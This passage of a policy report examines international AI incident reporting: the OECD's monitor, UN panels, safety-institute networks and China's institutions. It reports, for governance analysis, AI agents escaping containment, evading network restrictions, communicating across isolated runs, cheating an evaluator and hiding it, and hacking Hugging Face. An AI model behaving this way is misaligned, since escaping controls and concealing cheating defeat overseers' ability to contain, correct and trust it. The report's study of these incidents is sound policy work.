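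The process runs daily and collects articles on an event for four days. The methodology page describes no human check at any step, and the OECD says that it "does not independently verify" what the articles report.

It is hard to know how often the language models are wrong, because the methodology page gives no accuracy figures for them. Before November 2024 the monitor used an older kind of classifier, trained on 766 examples of incidents and 996 deliberately similar examples of other news. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, 89% of what this classifier flagged in a test were incidents, and it found 90% of the incidents in the test. A companion model, which the language models also replaced, picked the right type of harm only 57% of the time.

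Language models can do this kind of work reasonably well. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses one to rate the severity of harm in the AI Incident Database's entries. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* reports that the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as often as two experts agree with each other. The tracker's team still spot-checks the ratings and advises readers to treat any trend as only indicative.

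In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,565 entries, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Its growth rate is less clear, because the methodology page says around 10 new incidents and hazards are added a day in one place and 30 in another. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* put the average for 2025 at about 330 a month, or roughly 11 a day, which fits the lower figure.

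The OECD notes that incidents seem to attract more media attention than before but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the entries into 14 themes, among them synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some themes' share of coverage has grown while others' has shrunk. These are trends in media coverage, and a kind of harm can drop out of the news either because it has become rarer or because it is now too common to be newsworthy.

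The total also combines very different kinds of entries. Of the 20 newest entries in early December, ten were hazards, and eight of those recorded a warning or a forecast. One, titled "Elon Musk Warns of Existential AI Risks to Humanity", lists death as the type of harm. Another hazard in the same batch was an AI-driven cyberattack on two Greek ministries, which the authorities stopped before it did any damage. An investigator could learn something about how such attacks work from this near miss. The OECD's scale has no separate level for near misses, so the foiled attack and Musk's warning each count as one hazard.

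### Diplomacy filed as a hazard

In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States and China were considering formal talks on the risks of AI. News outlets around the world covered the story, and the OECD's monitor turned their articles into an entry titled *US-China Consider Formal AI Talks to Prevent Military and Economic Crises*. The entry lists the severity as "AI hazard" and the types of harm as death, economic damage and harm to the public interest.

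The entry shows every article's label, so readers can see how this happened. Event Registry had grouped 51 articles. The language model classified 27 as hazards and the other 24 as "complementary information", a category for background and policy news that has appeared in the monitor's entries but not in its published methodology. If the model had put two of the 27 in the second category instead, that category would have had the majority.

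Some nearly identical articles got different labels. The Indian site Mint ran a story with nearly the same headline as the Journal's. The model labelled the Journal's article a hazard, on the grounds that unmanaged AI competition could plausibly lead to a crisis. It labelled Mint's article complementary information, on the grounds that it described no specific hazard. The 51 articles also included one that didn't belong, a story in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei about an American request for Japanese companies to take part in exporting AI technology.

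The definition is part of the problem, because a hazard can be a mere "circumstance", and almost any circumstance involving AI and two rival militaries could plausibly lead to harm. The label therefore depends on whether the model classifies an article by the risk it mentions or by the event it reports, and the event is the better basis. In May, two governments were considering talks to make a crisis less likely, and it would be odd to count every further round of such talks as another AI hazard.

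The monitor's reliance on the press also shapes its record in a way that changing the definition would not fix. This entry concerns a proposal by two governments, one of them China's, but none of its 51 articles came from an outlet in mainland China. The articles in Chinese came from Taiwan and Hong Kong. Other entries may draw on mainland media.

### What the record is worth in a dispute

Suppose the payment crisis had really happened and diplomats from both countries opened the monitor a week later. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face gives an idea of what they would find.

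The monitor's first entry on the Hugging Face attack, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), is dated 20 July and does not say who was responsible. The next day's entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), attributes the attack to OpenAI's models. Later entries conflict. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates the attack to 11 to 13 July, and *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates it to 22 July, two days after the monitor first recorded it. An entry of 31 July, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), reports breaches at Hugging Face and a second company, Modal, and adds that no agents left OpenAI's network. A sixth entry, *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks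 on Hugging Face* (2026), followed in August.

The OECD acknowledges on its methodology page that the monitor is likely to misclassify articles as a separate event if they appear after the four-day window. Stories about a serious incident run for months. The AI Incident Database avoided this problem by having an editor maintain one entry with a timeline. The entry gives 11 July as the date of the incident and notes that this is inferred from Hugging Face's account. It then lists Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI's admission on 21 July and a technical reconstruction by outside researchers in September.

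The monitor's clutter is useful to diplomats, though, because the system writes each summary when it adds the entry and does not currently update it. The entries therefore preserve roughly what the press was reporting at the time. If a government later insisted that the culprit had been obvious from the start, the entry of 20 July would be evidence against that claim. A well-kept timeline can also show this, but only if its editor included the early reports.

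The shared vocabulary might help more. Two governments that both used the OECD's terms could at least say "serious incident, critical infrastructure, cause unknown" and mean the same thing. Governments don't have to be OECD members to use the terms, so two rivals could copy the definitions into their own agreement.

The monitor could give the diplomats only journalists' accounts of who or what caused the failure, the question that would matter most to them. The OECD has no access to a developer's logs, has no power to question the developer's staff, and makes no finding of cause. A language model writes each entry's explanation of why the event counts as an incident, working from the news coverage. The monitor also can't record an incident that nobody has made public. GovAI, a research organisation, points out in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public learned of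 the recent incidents with AI agents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, victims and government evaluators.

People may also give an entry more authority than it has. Each entry carries a notice that it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members. Yet on 4 December 2026 a post on the OECD's own AI policy blog, *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (2026), linked to an entry as its reference for recent incidents in which agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their testing environments. The post has its own disclaimer, and the link was a convenient reference, but in a dispute between governments a link like that could make an unchecked summary of three news articles look like an OECD finding.

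Beijing would have particular reasons to object. China is not a member of the OECD. Perset and colleagues thank dozens of contributors to the framework, including some from India, Brazil and Singapore, which are also not members, but nobody with a listed Chinese affiliation. The monitor can also repeat one side's view of a dispute from press coverage. An entry of 2 December 2026 lists Chinese companies' training of AI models on large numbers of Nvidia desktop chips as a hazard. According to the entry's own summary, the chips comply with American export rules, and no harm is reported. The training is classed as a hazard because of the worry that China might gain dangerous capabilities, and Chinese officials would hardly accept that as a neutral description.

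### What the OECD plans to change

OECD's *AI Incidents* describes press reports as a starting point, since many incidents never become public. It calls the monitor a "reality check" on the definitions and the reporting framework, and "not the final product". The entry on the US-China talks succeeded as a reality check because it exposed a definition that is too loose for a machine to apply consistently.

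The most important planned change is to let people submit incidents directly, using the 29 criteria. Perset and colleagues announced this in early 2025, and the OECD promised in *From deepfake scams to biased AI* that individuals, businesses and governments would be able to submit reports. In December 2026 the OECD was still developing the process. Direct submission would let a bank report a failure that no journalist had heard of. Someone would also need to check the reports, particularly if a company in one country blamed a model from another, and nobody does this in the current process.

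The OECD also intends to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. These would be the first entries based on the work of people who can demand documents and question witnesses. But most would arrive long after a crisis, and each would come from a court or regulator that answers to one of the two countries involved, or to neither.

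## United Nations proposals on AI incidents, 2023 to 2026

The OECD's monitor is limited by the organization's membership, which does not include China. The United States and China both belong to the United Nations (UN), as does almost every country where someone might rent a server. Since 2023, researchers and UN advisers have proposed that a worldwide body collect reports of AI incidents. Governments have since created two UN bodies for AI, but neither is responsible for collecting such reports.

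### An observatory modelled on climate science

*The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023) was an early and detailed proposal, published in July 2023 by six researchers, including Geoff Mulgan of University College London and Thomas Malone of MIT. They modeled the observatory on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the science for governments and leaves the choice of policy to them. The observatory would do the same for AI, but much faster.

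The first of its six tasks would be a global database of incidents in a standard format. Each record would describe what the AI system was for, how people used it, what happened, and how its developer had trained and tested it. Mulgan and colleagues expected standard reports to help governments coordinate across borders. They also thought the reports would make a dangerous misunderstanding less likely in an AI arms race, which they considered probable.

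These records would hold much more than the OECD's later framework requires, since a valid OECD report can omit even the system's name. They would also be much harder to obtain. The IPCC works mainly from published research, whereas the details of how a company trained a model are in its own files. The proposal acknowledges that developers keep much of the most important work secret. It suggests rules for giving outsiders access to the most influential models, and whistleblower rewards like those the US government pays. Rewards might work for ordinary corporate misconduct, but an engineer who sent a laboratory's records to an international body during a dispute between Washington and Beijing could well be prosecuted at home.

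Mulgan and colleagues knew that the observatory would have to win over the United States and China, among others. They mainly argued that no country gains from out-of-control AI, just as none gains from out-of-control pathogens. But China withheld data during the search for the origin of COVID-19, even though it had as much reason as any country to prevent another pandemic, so a shared interest may not be enough to secure cooperation.

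### From emergency response to voluntary sharing

In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI to work out how AI should be governed internationally. Its members, who served in a personal capacity, included James Manyika of Google, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer.

The UN AI Advisory Body published its interim report in December 2023. According to the press release (UN AI Advisory Body, 2023), the report centered on seven functions that global governance should perform, including monitoring risks, reporting incidents and coordinating the emergency response. If governments had adopted this function as written, some institution would have had a role from the first warning to the end of the crisis.

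*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, split up this function. It assigned monitoring to a proposed scientific panel, mentioned incident reporting in one line of its plan for a policy dialogue, and listed emergency response among the things a future agency might do.

| Task | Recommended in 2024 | Possible task of a later agency | What governments have created |
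|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks | A scientific panel with annual reports and extra reports on new risks | Watching AI systems that could threaten international peace and security | A panel with annual reports and briefs, for non-military AI only |
| Reporting incidents | Voluntary sharing at a dialogue held twice a year | Receiving reports of incidents and misuse | A dialogue, with no duty to report |
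| Investigating incidents | None | Investigating those reports and publicising serious breaches | None |
| Emergency response | None | Coordinating the response and remedies for harm | None |

At the dialogue, governments would share incidents that "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond". This test is odd because it measures the responder's capacity instead of the harm. The United States or China could decide that its agencies had coped and keep quiet about a very serious incident. A small country with a handful of specialists would meet the test much more often, and would have to admit to other governments that it had been overwhelmed. The International Health Regulations avoid this problem by using questions about the event itself. A meeting twice a year is also useful only for sharing lessons, since warnings would arrive months late.

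The Advisory Body asked for little because its consultations had convinced it that the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce "has not been made thus far", and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It concentrated on what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. It also found faults in the nuclear and aviation models. Nuclear controls work on specific materials, many of them held by states, while companies build and sell AI in many countries. Aviation rules assume that officials can easily tell civilian uses from military ones, which they can't do with general-purpose AI.

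The Body did describe what might justify an agency later:

- the prospect that someone will develop an AI system that people can't control or contain
- the use of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs that AI is becoming superintelligent

The second of these is a failure of attribution, so governments would start to build an agency for investigating incidents only after their existing investigators had failed to attribute one. The Body warned that, with systems this fast and opaque, waiting for a threat to emerge might make any response too late. It proposed a "watching brief" for experts and left the decision to governments.

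### What governments adopted

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, by consensus on 22 September 2024. They promised to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but the promise included nothing like the Advisory Body's line on sharing incidents. This may be partly because diplomats had already been negotiating the Compact for months when the Body released its final report, only three days before the adoption.

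The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), published by the panel, sets out the panel's mandate. The Assembly appoints 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. They write annual reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and shorter briefs on new issues. The first co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

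The Panel has more freedom than the IPCC, whose summaries for policymakers need line-by-line approval from governments. Nobody at the UN reviews or approves the Panel's findings, and its secretariat does not direct the scientific work. No government has the power over the Panel's conclusions that China had over those of the first COVID-19 study, though governments and companies can still withhold evidence.

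The Panel's restriction to non-military AI could lead to disputes. It relies on a distinction between civilian and military AI that the Advisory Body had said general-purpose AI blurs, although the Body wanted the UN to concentrate on civilian uses. In the hypothetical payment crisis, investigators would need to know whether a military unit had deployed the agent. If anyone alleged that one had, the accused government could argue that the case was outside the Panel's mandate, much as the Soviet Union disputed ICAO's right to investigate in 1983.

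The Panel met in March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July that covered seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026), the Panel warned that governments need evidence to govern AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Two years earlier, the Advisory Body had made almost the same point about waiting for a threat.

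Governments and other participants discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue is a forum for governments, companies, academics and civil society, and it has no investigators. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports speeches about child safety, sexual deepfakes and people without access to AI. It does not mention incident reporting, but a short news story leaves out much of a two-day conference.

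The Dialogue closed on 7 July, four days before the date the AI Incident Database gives for the intrusion into Hugging Face. The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, according to another Xinhua article, *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (Wang and Chen, 2026). A government that wanted to discuss the intrusion at the Dialogue would have to wait ten months.

### The Panel's first case

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, before the next Dialogue. The brief covers the Hugging Face incident, for which OpenAI had admitted two months earlier that its models were responsible. It summarises findings that, between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that should have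 stayed separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

The Panel took two months, which is fast for an international body. It could work that quickly because others had collected the evidence. It drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. If the companies had disclosed nothing, the Panel would have had no right to demand their logs. The case was also diplomatically easy because the developer and the victim were both American companies and no government had accused another.

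Besides describing the incident in its brief, the Panel noted that AI failures can cross national borders, and that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. This is one of the best arguments for a shared incident database. The Panel's mandate doesn't let it recommend one, so it could only list practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for others to consider.

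The same restriction affects the Advisory Body's conditions for creating an agency. The Panel found that stopping the agents in this case was no assurance that humans could reliably control more capable ones. This finding seems close to the first condition, the prospect of a system that people can't control, though the Panel did not predict a severe loss of control. Nobody is responsible for declaring that a condition has been met.

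The brief also drew criticism from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), who argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel had blamed the model for a company's conduct. Virginia Dignum had been a member of the Advisory Body. In their view, the system did what OpenAI had built it to do, because a harmful shortcut was the logical result of giving it a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They objected to wording such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail" (Artifactory is a program that stores software components) and wanted more attention to legal liability.

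Tucker and colleagues have a point about the wording, because a sentence with the agent as its subject makes it easy to forget who gave the agent its access. But they overstate how far the Panel excused the company. The Panel's press release gave the immediate lesson as "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", and the passage of the brief that they themselves quote attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and deployment. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can be careless with a model that also pursues goals nobody intended.

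The argument would be much more bitter between governments. Tucker and colleagues dispute only which cause to emphasize, not what the agents did, but that choice matters a great deal to whoever might have to pay. A state whose company built the model would presumably prefer to blame unpredictable AI, while the victim's government would prefer to blame negligence. A rule like Annex 13's on printing rejected comments would show readers of the Panel's briefs where an affected government disagreed.

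### Washington's objections and Beijing's new organisation

The United States has opposed a UN role in governing AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the Panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

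This is a weak objection to the Panel itself, because the Panel can't make rules or even recommend them. It makes more sense as a worry about what might follow the Panel. The United States has one vote among 193 in the General Assembly, and it is home to many of the companies whose records a UN investigator would want. Even without new powers, the Panel may scrutinize some companies more than others. Experts who depend on voluntary disclosure will mostly study companies that disclose, and the first brief was about an American company. A laboratory that hid a similar failure would escape their attention, whatever country it was in.

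China has taken the opposite position. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, which went further than the Advisory Body's recommendations a year later. But China has also built its own organisation. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported that Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai in July 2025. In an action plan released the same day, China called for countries to share information on AI safety threats and develop emergency responses.

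Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026, the same day Hugging Face disclosed its breach. The founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil. At least five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, had signed by the end of the month. The United States did not join. WAICO is based in Shanghai and operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global (2026), though its founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter. Guterres attended the ceremony and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative.

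WAICO's stated purposes do not clearly reflect the call for shared threat information and emergency response. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the aims as international cooperation, global governance and the development of AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Neither account mentions incidents, notification or investigation.

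WAICO's members could still agree on a standard format for the activity logs of AI agents, which would make logs from other countries easier for investigators to read. But the United States would be unlikely to accept findings from an organisation that China proposed and hosts, and China likewise has reasons to distrust the OECD's monitor.

### What universal membership adds

The Advisory Body compared seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles. Only the seven members of the G7 group of rich democracies had joined all of them, and 118 countries had joined none. An investigation may need evidence held in one of those 118 countries. In the payment crisis, the altered Chinese model ran on rented machines in a third country, and only that country's authorities could order the machines' owner to preserve the disks. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could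 not oblige them to do so, but a UN agreement could if the third country had signed it.

Wide membership also supplies people whom both sides might accept. The Panel's co-chairs come from Canada, a NATO member, and the Philippines, an American treaty ally, so neither country is neutral between the United States and China, but the other 38 members come from every region. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues that such panels need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and that they lose authority when the two are out of balance. An incident inquiry would strain that balance from the start, because a government expecting an unfavourable finding would have good reason to question how the Assembly had chosen the experts.

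Most UN members could contribute little technical expertise. Song Haitao, a Panel member who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, told the Geneva Dialogue that countries of the Global South generally lack the capacity for technical assessments and safety audits, according to Wang and Chen. A UN inquiry would therefore probably have to borrow specialists from a few countries, including the United States and China, or from the companies themselves. This can work when everyone cooperates, as it did when the Panel relied on METR and the two companies' disclosures. Without that cooperation, the Panel's experts could do little more than work from news reports, as the OECD's monitor does.

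The Security Council has more authority. The UN Charter allows it to investigate any situation that might endanger international peace, including one involving a military AI system. But the United States and China could each veto an inquiry, as the Soviet Union did in 1983.

Exchanging warnings quickly would require much less authority than investigating incidents. A list of round-the-clock contacts, like the one the IAEA keeps for nuclear accidents, would cost little and would not give anyone access to a company's logs. The Advisory Body did not include such a list in its seven recommendations, and the Panel's mandate covers writing reports but not keeping a list.

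## Incident sharing among AI safety institutes, 2023 to 2026

AI safety institutes have more direct access to evidence than the OECD or the UN. They are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, and companies let some of them try models before release. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, during a summit at Bletchley Park, England. According to TIME, the institutes were meant to give both governments the technical capacity to evaluate the safety of the newest models.

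Japan set up a third institute in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical bodies without regulatory powers. Their main work is evaluation, which means giving a model tasks to find out, for instance, whether it could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. In December 2025 the UK institute published findings on more than 30 advanced systems, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a Chinese-led report with foreign contributors.

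Companies grant this access voluntarily. It lets an institute run a model to see whether it repeats the behaviour that caused an incident, but an investigator would also want the record of what customers did with the model. The company keeps that record, and the British, American and Japanese institutes have no regulatory power to demand it. The EU's AI Office does similar testing but also regulates AI companies.

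Researchers had good reasons to think of the institutes as a place to exchange incident information. Institute staff can follow a technical account of a failure and know what to ask the developer. The institutes also belong to governments, so a warning from one institute to another would in effect be one state notifying another.

### What the founding texts promise

In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. Its fourth action calls on companies to "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" with each other, governments, civil society and academia. They should share information with public authorities "as appropriate", and the reporting "should safeguard intellectual property rights". The second action calls on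 companies to watch for incidents after release and encourages them to document the ones that people report.

All of this is "voluntary guidance". The code does not define an incident, set a reporting deadline or name an authority to receive reports. The governments committed to developing proposals for monitoring whether companies follow the code, but they did not commit to telling each other about incidents.

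The first intergovernmental text on AI incidents was the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued at the AI Seoul Summit in May and the UK government published. The leaders expressed a "shared intent to take steps" towards a common scientific understanding of AI safety. These steps "may include" several activities, including "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents". The leaders did not specify who would monitor incidents or who would be told about them. The network of institutes was still only a "shared ambition", although CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* describes the statement as the network's founding document.

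The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (Thurnherr, 2025) lists what the members agreed to share "as appropriate": research findings, results of domestic evaluations, ways of interpreting tests, and technical tools. The list does not include incidents, which the governments had named as an optional subject in May 2024. By November they had apparently settled on work that was easier to share.

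### Proposals for sharing through the institutes

Researchers went further than governments. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) covers the stage before any harm, when someone discovers that a model has a capability useful to both attackers and defenders. The finder would report the evidence to a clearing house, either voluntarily or because they were required to. The clearing house would pass noteworthy reports to "defenders", who could analyse the danger and respond. Because the discovery alone would prompt a report, the scheme would cover what the OECD calls a hazard. But it is designed for American agencies and companies, so a foreign government would still depend on the US government to pass the warning on.

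Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo suggested in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that institutes share information across borders through formal channels and, later, a central clearing house. They pointed to the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering and helps national financial intelligence units exchange information securely. They also thought that institutes might share their methods for testing national security risks only where their governments already shared intelligence. Otherwise, companies might stop volunteering models for tests because they would not know where the results would end up.

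Thurnherr's proposal is more specific about what the British and American institutes should send to the rest of the network. For each type of information, an institute would ask whether it might contain a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. The answers sort the information into three groups:

- **Share by default:** definitions of an AI incident, standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, and lessons about running an institute.
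- **Decide case by case:** risk forecasts, unfinished safety research, detailed test methods, and test results for models already on the market.
- **Hold back from the network:** detailed reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies, test results from before a model's release, and access to the model itself. An institute might still share these with a trusted ally.

Thurnherr's reason for withholding the cyber reports is sound, because a detailed account of how an intruder got in could help the next one steal a model. Thurnherr also allows that less detailed versions could go to the network. But the scheme gives members a common definition of an incident and withholds much of what they would need to understand one. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was a cyber incident at an AI company, and under these rules most members might have received only a summary.

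The scheme also sorts information by type, so no particular event obliges an institute to contact the others. Gomez and colleagues' test for when to escalate an incident would supply such a trigger. Under that test, the theft of a model's weights would call for an immediate international response, even before anyone had confirmed harm.

### From safety to measurement

Political support for the institutes changed soon after the San Francisco meeting. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of the previous administration's AI policy, and the American institute's founding director resigned shortly afterwards. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". About a third of the $11 million the United States had committed to the network was to come through USAID, which the Trump administration largely dismantled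 (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed its institute, which kept many of its core functions, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British government had already turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It kept its ten members, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

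The new name describes the work fairly. The members have tested models together since the beginning, and they presented the results of a first joint exercise at the launch, according to *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024). In July 2025 the UK institute published an account of another exercise, on AI agents. At their 2026 meeting in Seoul, the members completed their first best-practice guide for independent organisations that test AI. It covers how to make results comparable, how to draw out what a model can do, and which logs to keep, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AISI, 2026).

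This work could help an investigation, because laboratories in several countries might need to run the same model after an incident and compare what it did, and they would lose time if each used different settings. The Canadian institute has also argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withhold details that could help someone misuse a model, such as data on biological weapons. Investigators would face the same choice when they published their evidence.

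A joint test does not exercise the procedures governments would need during an emergency. The institutes choose the model and the date, and nobody has to decide whether to urgently contact a counterpart abroad or admit that a domestic company has lost control of an AI system. The World Internet Conference suggests learning from public health. In April 2026, WHO ran Polaris II, a simulated emergency in which several countries practised sharing information, moving staff and coordinating across borders.

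There is no known public record of the network's members exchanging an incident report. Neither the UK government's announcement of the new name nor UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting mentions incident sharing. Institutes may well talk privately, and the exchanges between trusted allies that Thurnherr has in mind would leave little public trace. Such exchanges could help the allies respond but would give other countries nothing to check.

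Other evidence also suggests that regular sharing is uncommon. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, describes the lessons of AI failures and attacks as "learned in isolation and shared inconsistently, if at all". The World Internet Conference reviewed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. It found reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses in six countries, and for notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises in seven. Such arrangements were more common for taking part in international bodies and standards work, where 14 countries had them. The review could have missed confidential arrangements.

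### China's counterpart

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but did not join the Seoul Statement. It was also absent from the network's San Francisco meeting and had no official national institute at the time, as ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* reported.

China presented its AI safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), three months later, on the sidelines of the Paris summit. CnAISDA describes its role as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar institutions abroad, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*. It is a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues found no sign in mid-2025 that it had its own staff or budget. Its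 address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English.

CnAISDA does not test models itself, though several of its members do. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who announced the association, said it had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which department had provided it. A foreign institute with an urgent warning could therefore call CnAISDA, but could not be sure the warning would reach an official who could act on it.

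The association's launch document is about as vague on incidents as the Western texts. It calls for more "information sharing" about safety standards, regulation and research, puts the UN at the centre of global discussions, and gives safety institutes a supporting role. The English version also proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. The Chinese version refers to giving early warning of such systems, which is closer to notification, but neither version specifies who would warn whom.

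At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, China's leaders called for domestic systems for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, according to the official account. If ministries run these systems, they will presumably also hold the incident information, and CnAISDA would have to ask them for it.

Among the network's members, the UK institute has approached Chinese organisations, and Singapore has worked with the Beijing Academy on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Contact with the US government is harder, partly because the Beijing Academy is on the Entity List, a US list of organisations subject to trade restrictions. Adan and colleagues proposed letting selected Chinese experts or research centres join the network as associates or observers, with access to some of its resources but no vote. This might work for research,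 but if an incident involved a Chinese model, the Chinese government would be unlikely to accept a status that let the other members see the evidence first.

### Would Beijing accept the network's findings?

Most of the network's members are treaty allies of the United States, and a close ally coordinates it. If it cleared an American company after an incident, Chinese officials could easily dispute the finding. The British and American institutes need the goodwill of the companies whose models they test, and Araujo and colleagues note that critics already question whether this closeness affects their impartiality. An institute can also be involved in an incident, as the UK institute was in July 2026, when a model it was testing attacked a real software project. CAISI may take part in the new US-China channel, but it would do so as a representative of the US government.

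Confidentiality would make the network's findings even harder for Beijing to accept. Thurnherr recommends caution partly because a leak could help geopolitical rivals, so members would be least willing to release the evidence that Beijing would most want to see. South Korea had a similar complaint in 1992, when Russia gave it a transcript from the airliner's recorders but kept the tapes.

Test results are easier to trust if the other side can repeat them. In the invented payment crisis, a laboratory in the network could publish exactly how it had tested the original Chinese open-weight model, and a laboratory in Beijing could download the same weights and repeat the test. Before either side could test the altered copy, someone would have to recover it from the rented machines and give it to both. The American model was running on its developer's own servers, so Chinese testers would need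 the company's cooperation to examine the exact version involved. Beijing could reasonably object to a procedure that let everyone test Chinese models but only American and allied testers examine American ones. Even a repeatable test would show only how a model tends to behave, so the two governments would still need the logs to find out who had given it instructions.

Agreement on methods looks more achievable. Zeng Yi, who served on the UN's Advisory Body and leads a safety institute in Beijing, co-led the World Internet Conference's report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors included staff from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and the British Standards Institution. The report recommends common fields for incident reports, specialist cross-border contact points, escalation criteria and response deadlines. It suggests drawing on the OECD's reporting framework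 and lists the OECD's monitor among its sources, which makes Chinese experts less likely to reject these tools simply because of where they came from. The report covers only non-military AI and does not represent any government's position.

Singapore may be the network member best placed to pass such methods between the two sides, because it has already tested models with a Chinese institute. It could share a testing protocol fairly easily, but sharing a confidential incident report would be much harder because Singapore would need permission from the partner that supplied it.

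## National reporting laws and tests of when to alert other countries, 2024 to 2026

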